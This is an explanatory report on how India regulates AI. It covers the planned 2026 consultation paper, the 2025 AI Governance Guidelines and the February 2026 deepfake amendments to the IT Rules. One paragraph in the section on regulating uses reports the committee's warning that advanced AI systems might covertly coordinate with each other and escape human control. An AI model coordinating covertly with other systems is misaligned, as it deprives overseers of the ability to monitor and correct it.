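# India's October 2026 plan for an AI regulation consultation paper

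## How India makes rules for technology

On 8 October 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would publish a consultation paper on regulating artificial intelligence within a month. The paper will mainly cover the safety of AI use, along with deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to look real) and other harms, and later regulations will be based on it, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late by 6 December and that the IT ministry cited developments in advanced AI models.

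A consultation paper sets out a problem and possible rules for public comment, and has no legal force. The government intends this one as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The Indian government uses "techno-legal" to mean combining legal duties with technical tools such as labels, detectors and tests. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said in a January 2026 statement carried by Public TV that the approach "embeds legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design".

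Whether the result of the consultation is binding depends on which legal instrument the government chooses and who has the power to issue it.

### Who decides

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) drafts national rules on AI and online platforms, but other parts of the government also influence them. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) drew on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and found several competing views within the government. MeitY favoured a light touch. A member of the prime minister's economic advisory council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official working on AI policy complained that MeitY was doing too little. Mohanty and Sahu also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence because both work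 across ministries. These findings date from 2024, and MeitY's position has changed since.

Only Parliament can pass an Act, but ministers introduce nearly all the bills that pass. According to PRS Legislative Research, which tracks Parliament, only 14 bills from members outside the government have ever become law, the last in 1970. So an AI law needs the cabinet's backing before it has much chance in Parliament.

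Sector regulators have their own powers. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises lenders, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises the securities markets. Independent Directors Databank (2026), summarising a government white paper, lists both among the bodies whose rules already form part of India's AI governance. A bank that uses an AI model to score loan applicants therefore answers to the RBI for its lending, whatever MeitY does about AI in general. A new AI law would have to accommodate those powers or override them.

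The courts can strike down a law or rule that breaches the constitution, and they can push the government to legislate. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that any infringement must be proportionate to the need for it. Judges sometimes act where no specific law exists. In 2023 a famous actor won court protection against the unauthorised use of the actor's personality by AI. *TMT 2025* (Chandan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) lists the case among the sources of Indian AI law.

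### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Parliament | Yes | Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) |
| Rules | The government, using a power in an Act | Yes, within the limits of that Act | The 2021 rules for online platforms and digital media (the IT Rules) |
| Advisory | A ministry | Creates no new duty by itself | MeitY's advisories on AI, 2023–24 |
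| Guideline | A ministry or regulator | Only if an Act gives it force | MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which do not bind |

The second row matters most for AI. Rules are always made under an Act, which their opening words identify. For example, the government issued data-protection rules in 2025 "in exercise of powers conferred by" section 40 of the data-protection Act, as quoted in The Week's *Govt notifies DPDP Rules implementation planned in phases spread over 12-18 months* (2025). Because the IT Rules are made under the IT Act, MeitY can change them without taking a bill through Parliament, as it did in February 2026 to tighten platforms' duties on deepfakes. But it cannot use them to regulate anything outside the scope of the IT Act, which Parliament passed in 2000. Amending the Act is a middle course. MeitY was considering this in 2024 because it would take less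 time than a new law, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

Advisories are less clear-cut. In a March 2024 advisory, MeitY told companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and to comply immediately. After strong objections from industry, the ministry withdrew the advisory and replaced it with one dated 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement and, among other things, told platforms to label AI output that might be unreliable. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first version resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

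The episode gives a fair idea of how much legal weight an advisory carries. The IT Act contains no licensing scheme for AI models, and a ministry cannot create one through an advisory. But Chandan and colleagues describe MeitY's advisories as issued under the IT Act and the IT Rules, so a company that ignores one risks the ministry later arguing that it only spelled out a duty the company already had.

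Indian government guidelines differ in legal status. The AI Governance Guidelines are principles and recommendations, while the 2023 guidelines on dark patterns (website designs that trick users into choices they did not intend) are based on consumer-protection law. The dark-pattern guidelines also apply to AI service providers.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

Much of what the IT Act requires of online companies depends on whether they are intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on content for others, such as social networks. Section 79 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, meaning they are not liable for what their users post if they meet set duties. The IT Rules contain many of those duties, so MeitY can add conditions to the protection by amending the rules.

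Suppose a user posts a fake video in which a well-known actor appears to recommend a fraudulent investment, and a court orders a social network to take it down. The network did not make the video, and the safe harbour shields it from a claim over what the user did. But The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that since February 2026 platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or a competent authority flags it. If the network leaves the video up until the next day, it can lose the safe harbour, and the actor may then sue the network as well as the user. The network would have lost its best defence, but the actor would still have to prove that it broke some other law.

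This arrangement suits a company that hosts other people's videos much better than it suits a chatbot company. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, in reply to a user's prompt, so it is hard to say whose content it is. The IT Act sorts digital services into intermediaries and publishers, and Mohanty and Sahu quote a lawyer who said that these definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. If a chatbot company is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour to lose, so the threat that makes social networks comply has no effect on it. Mohanty and Sahu recommended rewriting the liability rules to match the chain of companies that build, supply and use an AI system.

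### From consultation paper to rules in force

The Legislative Department's *Legislation* (2025), a chapter of the government's manual of parliamentary procedure, describes the official route to a new Act. The steps below follow that route, with a consultation paper added at the start and rules at the end.

1. MeitY publishes the consultation paper and collects comments. Nothing obliges it to go on to a bill; it may decide that new rules under an existing Act are enough.
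2. MeitY works out why a law is necessary and what it should contain, and asks the Ministry of Law and Justice whether the plan is legally and constitutionally sound.
3. Lawyers draft the bill. Under the manual this is the law ministry's job, ordinarily within thirty days of receiving the proposal, and the sponsoring ministry "will not attempt a draft". PRS Legislative Research gives a different account, in which the sponsoring ministry drafts and the law ministry checks. MeitY put out a draft data-protection bill under its own name in 2022, which fits the second account better.
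4. The cabinet considers the draft, together with a note on the need for it, its implications and the views of other ministries. It can approve the bill or ask for changes.
5. The minister introduces the bill in one of Parliament's two houses, normally after seven days' notice in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, or five in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. Either house may send it to a committee. Once both have passed it and the president has assented, it is an Act.
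6. The government brings the Act into force by notification, that is, by publishing a notice in the official gazette. MeitY drafts the detailed rules, usually asks for comments again, and notifies those as well.

The law ministry adopted a policy on public consultation in February 2014, and the Department of Telecommunications' *Policy on pre-legislative consultation* (2014) reproduces the text. The policy covers rules as well as bills. Before a proposal goes to the cabinet, the ministry in charge should publish the draft law for at least thirty days. If it has no draft, it should at least publish the justification, essential elements, cost and likely effect on people's rights and livelihoods. It should also post a summary of the comments on its website.

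An AI consultation paper could count as this publication if it described the proposed law in enough detail. A paper that only listed questions would not count, so MeitY would have to consult the public again on the draft bill.

*The need and means for Pre-Legislative Consultation in India*, a study of legislation from 2014 to 2023, found that the pre-legislative consultation policy is non-binding and that ministries often overlook it. According to figures in The Hindu from about 2021, 227 of the 301 bills introduced since the policy began had no prior consultation, and at least 40 of the other 74 did not meet the thirty-day minimum. At most 34 bills, or about one in nine, met it.

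Consultations that do take place vary a good deal in quality. *A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) describes how Civis, where both authors work, graded 286 of them from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The average was 3.73 for stating clearly what the government proposed, 2.54 for assessing the effects, 1.59 for reporting on the responses afterwards and 1.49 for reaching the people concerned. These averages mix central ministries with state governments and regulators, so they are a weak guide to MeitY, but they suggest that people who comment on an Indian proposal seldom find out what happened to their comments.

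### How long it took for data protection

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's data-protection law and the nearest precedent for a new technology statute from MeitY. It went through most of these steps, some of them twice.

The government appointed an expert committee under the judge B. N. Srikrishna in 2017, the year of the Supreme Court's privacy ruling. Singh's *DPDP framework unfolds with staged compliance plan* treats that ruling as a call for a dedicated law. The committee reported in July 2018, and a first draft bill dates from the same year. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, the government introduced a bill in December 2019, a joint parliamentary committee reported on it in December 2021, and the government withdrew it in August 2022. The government released a new draft for comment that November.

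The cabinet approved the new bill on 5 July 2023, and it reached the Lok Sabha on 3 August, according to IAPP's *India's proposed Digital Personal Data Protection Bill arrives before Parliament*. Parliament enacted it eight days later, on 11 August, after five years of drafts.

MeitY released draft rules on 3 January 2025, almost seventeen months after the Act passed. It held meetings in seven cities and received 6,915 comments, according to the government's own account, Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). The bureau dates the final rules to 14 November 2025, while Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* puts the gazette notice on the 13th. The process took seven years and four months from the committee's report to the notified rules.

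Rules may not apply as soon as they are notified. At first, only the definitions and the provisions on the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, took effect. The main duties on companies start in May 2027, according to a note by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*. An intermediate stage began in November 2026. It lets firms apply to the Board to become consent managers, which run platforms where people can give or withdraw consent to the use of their data, as Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) explains. But on 14 November the Board still had no chairperson or members. MeitY had invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May but had not finalised the appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

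India's data protection law probably took unusually long, because the bill raised hard questions about the state's own use of personal data and the government dropped one version and started again. An AI law could pass faster. But even the quickest stretch of the DPDP Act's history, from the draft of November 2022 to enactment in August 2023, took nine months, and it began with a finished draft bill, a later stage than a consultation paper.

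## Why India decided against a separate AI law in 2025

The government wavered on AI rules for more than two years before deciding in November 2025 that it did not need a separate law. In April 2023 it told Parliament it was "not considering bringing a law" on AI. Around the same time, according to Mohanty and Sahu, MeitY published a blueprint for a proposed Digital India Act that included regulating high-risk AI systems. Rana and Agrawal write in *Call for focused approach to AI regulation in India* that the government was still drafting that Act after January 2025 and reconsidering when to release it.

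### Promises and advisories, 2023–24

On 23 November 2023 Vaishnaw met social media companies to discuss deepfakes. "We will start drafting regulation today itself," he told reporters, according to Daily Excelsior's *New regulation to tackle deepfakes soon; Vaishnaw meets social media platforms*. The regulation could be an amendment, new rules or a new law. The Week's *Deepfake row* (2023) reported that the government would try to finish the draft in the coming weeks.

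No draft appeared that year. On 26 December MeitY sent platforms an advisory instead, and JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) reported that the government would amend the IT Rules only "if and when required". In February 2024 Pramod Tiwari, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government planned any new policy on deepfakes. MeitY's written reply, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), lists the December advisory and duties already in the IT Rules, such as removing a morphed image within 24 hours of a complaint from the person shown. The reply mentions no new rules, so eleven weeks after promising regulation, the government was presenting the existing rules as its answer. MeitY did not publish draft deepfake amendments until the autumn of 2025.

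The short-lived advisory of 1 March 2024, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), went much further. It required permission to offer Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" model, and companies had to send the ministry a status report within fifteen days. It did not define "unreliable", and since every language model makes mistakes, a literal reading covered every chatbot on the market. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, linked the advisory to an answer about the prime minister that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist in the run-up to national elections.

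The revised advisory of 15 March dropped both the permission requirement and the status reports, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* criticised the ministry for still not saying how to identify an unreliable model or which legal provision the ministry was relying on.

### The subcommittee and the techno-legal approach

MeitY had meanwhile begun slower work on a general AI policy. It set up a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023, two weeks before Vaishnaw promised deepfake rules, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the subcommittee. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) adds that the principal scientific adviser chaired the advisory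 group above it.

The subcommittee published its report for comment in January 2025. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, the subcommittee wanted a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries. It also wanted regulation to become techno-legal, or "digital by design". Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) describes this as a move from "command-and-control" regulation towards laws that technology helps to carry out.

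For example, an ordinary rule would forbid people to post a fake video of a politician and leave the police to find out who did. A techno-legal rule might also require the company behind the video generator to put a hidden mark in everything the generator makes, so that a platform's software can recognise the video and label it before anyone complains.

The Internet Governance Project objected that the subcommittee assumed watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools would be enough, and doubted that these measures could deal with bias, misuse or gaps in accountability. The doubt about bias seems right, because labelling a CV-screening tool lets applicants know that software assessed them but doesn't make the assessment fairer. Rana and Agrawal likewise note that the report acknowledged AI bias but did not recommend specific requirements to reduce it.

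Other readers thought the report might lead to more regulation than the government had been promising. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report a Medley of Approaches*, argued that implementing several of its recommendations could depart from a "light-touch" policy. The final version moved toward less regulation, and LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called it a "significantly changed revision" of the January text.

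### What the guidelines recommend

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the report. In July 2025 it formed a new committee, again chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final text. The members included ministry officials, a Microsoft researcher, a technology lawyer and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the 2024 study with Sahu. MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The official launch notice, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), confirms the year, which some reports from October 2026 wrongly give as 2026.

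The committee began with seven principles, or sutras, which it adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the RBI:

- Trust is the Foundation: people and firms will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
- People First: humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
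- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on what each company does, the risk of harm and the care it owes.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations, to the extent that is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies and use resources sparingly.

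Read strictly, "Innovation over Restraint" favours innovation only when other things are equal, and they are not equal once there is good evidence of harm. But it also means that a regulator who wants to act before there is such evidence has to explain why.

The recommendations fall into six areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Wider access to data and subsidised computing power; tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI |
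| Capacity building | Training for the public, for officials who buy AI systems and for police who investigate AI-enabled crime |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws, with amendments where they have gaps; "sandboxes" where firms can test new systems with some legal immunity |
| Risk mitigation | An Indian scheme for classifying risks; a national database of AI incidents; voluntary safeguards |
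| Accountability | Liability that depends on a company's role, the risk and the care it took; channels for complaints |
| Institutions | A coordinating group, an expert committee and more resources for the AI Safety Institute |

An action plan sorts the work into short-, medium- and long-term steps, without dates. In the short term, the government would set up the new bodies, look for gaps in the law and work out who is liable for what. It would amend existing laws in the medium term. New laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities" appear only in the long-term list, so the committee foresaw AI legislation, but as a last resort.

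The coordinating body would be the AI Governance Group, a small permanent group of ministries and regulators chaired by the principal scientific adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The committee that proposed this arrangement did not recommend giving any of these bodies the power to fine a company or order a product off the market. That power stays with sector regulators such as the RBI, and only where they already have it.

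The committee asked companies mainly for voluntary measures: codes of practice, technical standards, self-certification and published reports on risk. Firms that took part could get access to sandboxes, technical help or a government rating. They could also report their own AI incidents to the database without risking a penalty. For firms that did not, the committee counted on reputation, competitors and civil society groups reporting violations, and parliamentary hearings. It expected to ask for more in sensitive sectors such as health and finance, and thought regulators might make some voluntary measures compulsory once experience had shown which ones worked.

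The committee was more cautious than the subcommittee about technical tools. It defined the techno-legal approach as one in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Its example was India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a data-sharing system first used in finance, which releases a person's records only with a digital token representing their consent. Developers could use the same kind of token when training AI models on personal data. But the committee warned that privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that controlling the training data does little to control how people use the finished model. It therefore also wanted bias audits, transparency and sector rules, which partly answers the Internet Governance Project's objection.

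### Regulating uses instead of the technology

The committee concluded that a separate law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". Under India's approach, as the committee described it, sector regulators oversee particular uses of AI and the government leaves "the underlying technology itself" unregulated. The committee reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and is "neither inherently beneficial nor harmful", so any harm depends on how people use it, and Indian law already covers many of the harmful uses. It also thought that heavy compliance duties could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is the country's main aim at this stage. Finally, it wanted regulators to collect evidence before they write rules, because they do not yet fully understand how the companies that build, supply and use AI depend on one another.

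The decision was close to the consensus of the time. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement in government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the moment. None of the industry representatives they spoke to wanted one. The main dissenters were a group of lawyers who thought existing statutes would not cover the unintended effects of AI used nationwide.

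The strength of the argument depends on how completely existing law covers the harmful uses of AI. An annex to the guidelines matches kinds of harm with statutes. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake may break the IT Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code of 2023. A company that exaggerates how reliable its AI service is may break the Consumer Protection Act. In such cases the use of AI makes little difference, because the law already forbids the act.

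Hiring is a harder case for relying on existing law. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the annex lists statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and the castes and tribes that India's constitution specially protects. A job applicant whom a tool rejected because of religion would get little help from these statutes. Rana and Agrawal note more broadly that Indian law has no provisions requiring AI systems to be fair or transparent.

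The committee proposed filling gaps in existing law by amending the relevant statutes. For instance, AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee asked for a review of the Act that bans prenatal sex selection. Amending individual statutes is quicker than drafting a general AI law and less likely to burden people who have nothing to do with the problem, but it only works for gaps that somebody has noticed.

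It also works less well for dangers from a model's own abilities. The committee listed loss of control over AI systems among the main risks and warned that advanced systems might covertly coordinate with each other. No sector regulator is responsible for that, and the danger could arise before anyone has put the model to a particular use. The committee's safeguards were human review of critical decisions, automatic cut-offs where humans are too slow, and regular testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. Most of these duties would fall on whoever runs the system rather than on the company that trained the model.

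Large technology companies disagreed about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. According to Mohanty and Sahu, Microsoft had called for new laws on "highly capable AI foundation models", while Google wanted India to regulate particular uses. Google also makes foundation models, so it had a stake in this choice. Indian companies had reason to be wary of Google's option, because rules on uses apply to the firms that deploy AI. One startup founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's competitive advantage lies in applications and that any rules for deployers should take this into account.

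### The statement to Parliament

At the launch, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible". Six weeks later, on 19 December 2025, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada took the same position in the Rajya Sabha. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning a single law for all sectors, was not required at that stage. Prasada said the guidelines relied on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and sector-specific regulations, and created no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The government was also funding research on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity tools at leading institutes.

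Two of those supports were weaker than they sounded. Companies' main duties under the DPDP Act would not take effect for more than a year. The IT Act was fully in force, but the guidelines had just said that it needed amending to clarify how it applies to AI.

Prasada also said in the statement that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That claim is too strong, because the guidelines are not binding. If no existing rule covers a model, a company can ignore the guidelines without breaking any law.

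### Objections and the government's answers

The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* argued against voluntary commitments. It said the guidelines put speed of deployment ahead of precaution and people's rights, and created no enforceable duties even for high-risk uses by the state in welfare and policing. The point about the state is the more serious one, because police forces that use facial recognition have no regulator comparable to the RBI for banks, and no competitors to press them to follow good practice. An activist whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 said the government's own use of AI needed intervention most urgently because it was the most likely to affect people's legal rights.

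The committee recommended that voluntary measures come first and said binding ones might follow. It conceded that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and asked regulators to enforce existing law promptly and predictably. This approach is reasonable for companies in closely supervised sectors, but it barely addresses police use of AI.

Lawyers worried more about liability. The safe harbour protects an intermediary only if it does not modify the content it passes on, a condition that is hard for a system that generates content to meet. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) concluded that most AI developers are unlikely to count as intermediaries. The committee largely agreed, writing that the safe harbour appears not to cover many systems that generate or modify content.

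If a bank builds a chatbot on a foreign company's model and the chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, the customer could blame the developer or the bank, and either of them might blame the customer's prompt. Rana and Agrawal had pointed out after the January report that existing law does not settle who is liable. The committee proposed "graded" liability, which would depend on what each party did, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. A court could apply those criteria if they were in a statute, but as recommendations they did little to clarify the bank's legal position. The committee asked the government to amend the IT Act.

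AZB & Partners read the policy as a decision to let AI develop first and intervene more firmly later, depending on the risks. The guidelines do not specify how much risk would justify a new law. They say that MeitY "may" publish a compliance timetable within nine to twelve months, a window that ran from August to November 2026. On 23 October, during that window, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

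## The deepfake rules of February 2026

MeitY decided against a separate AI law but still made binding rules under existing laws. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it published the guidelines, the ministry released draft amendments to the IT Rules on deepfakes. It notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and gave platforms ten days to prepare before the amendments took effect on 20 February.

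### The draft and the industry's objection

The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, introduced the legal term "synthetically generated information", defined as information "artificially or algorithmically" created or altered by computer so that it reasonably appeared authentic or true. Takshashila Institution's *Meity's yet another definitional stretch* (2025) complained that MeitY's drafts tend to define key terms too broadly, and cited this definition as the latest example. Read literally, the definition covered an email written by a chatbot and a holiday photo sharpened by a phone.

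Companies whose tools make such content would have had to mark all of it. The mark on a picture or video would have had to cover at least a tenth of the visible area, and the mark on audio would have had to be audible during the first tenth of the clip. The draft let companies use metadata instead of a label but required the metadata to be visible or audible too, which makes little sense because metadata is stored inside a file, where viewers normally do not see it. Large social networks would also have had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic, check the answers and label the synthetic ones.

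The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a trade body for online companies, called the draft "unimplementable". That seems fair for the definition, since no company could label every file that software had touched, but less fair for the user declarations. Adding a tick box to an upload page is easy, though checking whether people tick it honestly is much harder.

Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025) gave the deadline for comments as 6 November. So MeitY at first allowed fifteen days, half the minimum set by the government's consultation policy.

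The final text, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, met several of the objections. MeitY narrowed the definition, added exclusions and replaced the one-tenth label with a "prominent" one. Companies now have to embed metadata only "to the extent technically feasible". MeitY kept the declarations and checks almost unchanged.

But MeitY also added duties that had not been in the October draft. It listed kinds of synthetic content that tools must refuse to make, and it cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. The draft had kept the 36-hour limit, so commenters had no reason to discuss a three-hour one. The three-hour limit has since become the most disputed part of the amendments.

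### What counts as synthetic

The final definition of synthetically generated information covers audio, images and video that have been artificially or algorithmically created or altered and that appear real. The material must also depict a person or event in a way that is likely to seem "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

A cartoon of the prime minister fails the last test. A photorealistic picture of a family that does not exist probably passes it, because the people look real even though nobody has been impersonated. The definition does not cover text, so an AI-written news story full of invented quotations needs no label under these rules. However, ProKerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes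 in a reply to the Lok Sabha.

MeitY excluded three kinds of content:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning of the original.
- Ordinary documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including ones with illustrative or hypothetical content, unless the result is a false document or false electronic record.
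- Changes made only to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, provided they do not alter any material part of the original.

The ministry published an FAQ on 11 February, the day after it notified the rules. According to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*, the ministry confirmed in the FAQ that teaching materials and technical improvements need no label if they do not misrepresent anything.

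Some cases remain hard to classify. Suppose a company uses AI to dub a lecture into Tamil in the lecturer's cloned voice. MeitY excluded translation, but the software has generated a new soundtrack, which looks like a material part of the lecture. The rules also have no exclusion for satire or parody, so a realistic spoof of a minister counts as synthetic and could be found "likely to deceive".

### Duties on companies that offer AI tools

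An intermediary that offers a tool for making or spreading synthetic content has to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing anything unlawful with it. MeitY named four categories in particular:

- Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content.
- False documents and false electronic records.
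- Content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition.
- Deceptive depictions of a real person's identity, voice, actions or statements, or of an event that did not happen.

The second category does not fit the definition well. The list applies only to synthetically generated information, which must show a person or an event, and an AI-made degree certificate shows neither. MeitY evidently meant to cover forged documents, since its exclusion for ordinary documents does not extend to false ones, but a defendant could argue that the certificate falls outside the definition. Forgery is still a crime under other laws.

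All lawful synthetic content needs a label that viewers easily notice or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Where feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, with a unique identifier that shows which company's tool produced the file. The rules do not require the identifier to reveal who used the tool, so investigators would have to ask the company for its records to find out.

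The company may not offer users a way to remove or hide the label or metadata. This prevents a company from selling a label-free premium version of its video generator, but does not prevent users from cropping out the label with other software. The rules leave open the technical question of how well labels and metadata survive such editing.

An intermediary must remind its users at least once every three months that it can suspend them for breaking its terms and that unlawful posts may lead to punishment. Companies with synthetic-media tools must add a warning about misusing them. The warning must say that a victim may be able to learn who was responsible, where the law allows it.

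All these duties apply only to intermediaries, and a company that sells access to its own image model might not be one. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July that this depends on the nature of each service and the functions it performs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and there may then be no service in between on which the rules could place a duty.

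### Declarations and checks on large platforms

The rules for uploads apply to "significant social media intermediaries", which are social networks with more than five million registered users in India. Before such a network shows a post, it must ask the user to declare whether the content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. If the user declares that the content is synthetic, or the check shows that it is, the network must label it.

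The rules are less clear about how much the network must achieve. MeitY's explanation in the rules limits the duty to "reasonable and proportionate technical measures", which sounds like a duty to make an effort. But the same sentence requires the network to ensure that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label. No detector catches everything, so a network could use the best one available and still break that requirement. A separate provision treats the network as having failed in its duty if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" content that breaks the rules. The word "knowingly" suggests that MeitY had negligent or complicit platforms in mind, not ones with imperfect software, but a court would still have to settle the question.

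The network also has to check before publication. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on a government information portal, confirms this reading. Before 2026, most of platforms' duties under the IT Rules applied only after someone had complained. Now a large network has to examine every picture and video that Indian users post, almost all of which are innocent.

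### Faster removal

The amendments shortened every deadline for dealing with unlawful or disputed content.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
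| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit covers any unlawful information that a court or authorised officer orders a platform to remove, whether or not it was made with AI, though news reports often describe it as a rule about AI content. The possible grounds for an order include national security and public order, as DW noted in its report on the amendments.

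An officer who sends such a notice needs written authorisation and must give reasons. A police officer must also be at least a deputy inspector general, but a force may have several officers with this power. Ministries can also send notices, and in May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification under the same rule for sending them to platforms.

A platform that fails in these duties does not face a fine under the IT Rules, but it risks losing safe harbour, its main legal defence. MeitY also ensured that a platform does not lose safe harbour for removing content to comply with the rules or because its automated tools found a violation. Platforms therefore risk more by leaving up unlawful content than by wrongly removing a lawful post, for which the amendments add no penalty, so cautious platforms will remove content when in doubt.

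### A fake video uploaded at noon

Suppose someone uses an online video generator to make a clip in which a politician falsely announces that polling stations will close early, then uploads it to a large social network at noon.

| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before noon | The user asks the generator for the clip | If the company behind the generator is an intermediary, it must have reasonable technical measures to refuse, because the clip is a deceptive depiction of a real person |
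| 12:00 | The user uploads the clip and declares that it is not synthetic | The network must check the declaration before it shows the clip, and label the clip if the check finds it synthetic |
| 12:40 | The politician's office complains of impersonation | The network must remove the clip by 14:40 |
| 15:00 | The clip is still up, and an authorised police officer sends a reasoned notice | The network must remove it by 18:00 |
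| 17:00 | A court also orders removal | This deadline would be 20:00, but the earlier ones still stand |
| After removal | Other users upload copies | The network must use technical tools to find exact copies of content it removed on an official order |

None of the deadlines starts at upload, so if nobody complained and no officer noticed, the clip could stay up all day without the network missing one. A network that discovers a breach of the labelling rules itself must take "expeditious and appropriate action", but MeitY set no limit in hours for doing so.

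In this example the fastest route is the politician's own complaint, which needs neither the police nor a judge. An official order would also require the platform to look for exact copies of the clip. That duty applies only to content removed on an order from a court or an authorised officer, so the complaint alone would not trigger it. The duty existed before 2026, but platforms only had to "endeavour" to use tools for it until MeitY removed that word. It covers only copies "exactly identical in content", so somebody who trims two seconds from the clip or flips the picture has a good chance of getting it past a tool built for exact matches. The politician's office would then have to complain again. Getting the clip removed from other social networks would take separate complaints or orders.

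An honest declaration at noon might have changed the result. The network would have labelled the clip prominently, and the uploader could argue that a labelled clip is unlikely to deceive and so is not forbidden. That argument should work for an obvious joke, but it would be much weaker for a false statement about voting hours, which people might believe or share without looking at the label.

### Labels for the whole length of a video

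The amendments require a "prominent" label, but it does not have to stay on the screen. On 21 April 2026, two months after they took effect, MeitY proposed requiring "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content". ThePrint explained that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would then no longer be enough.

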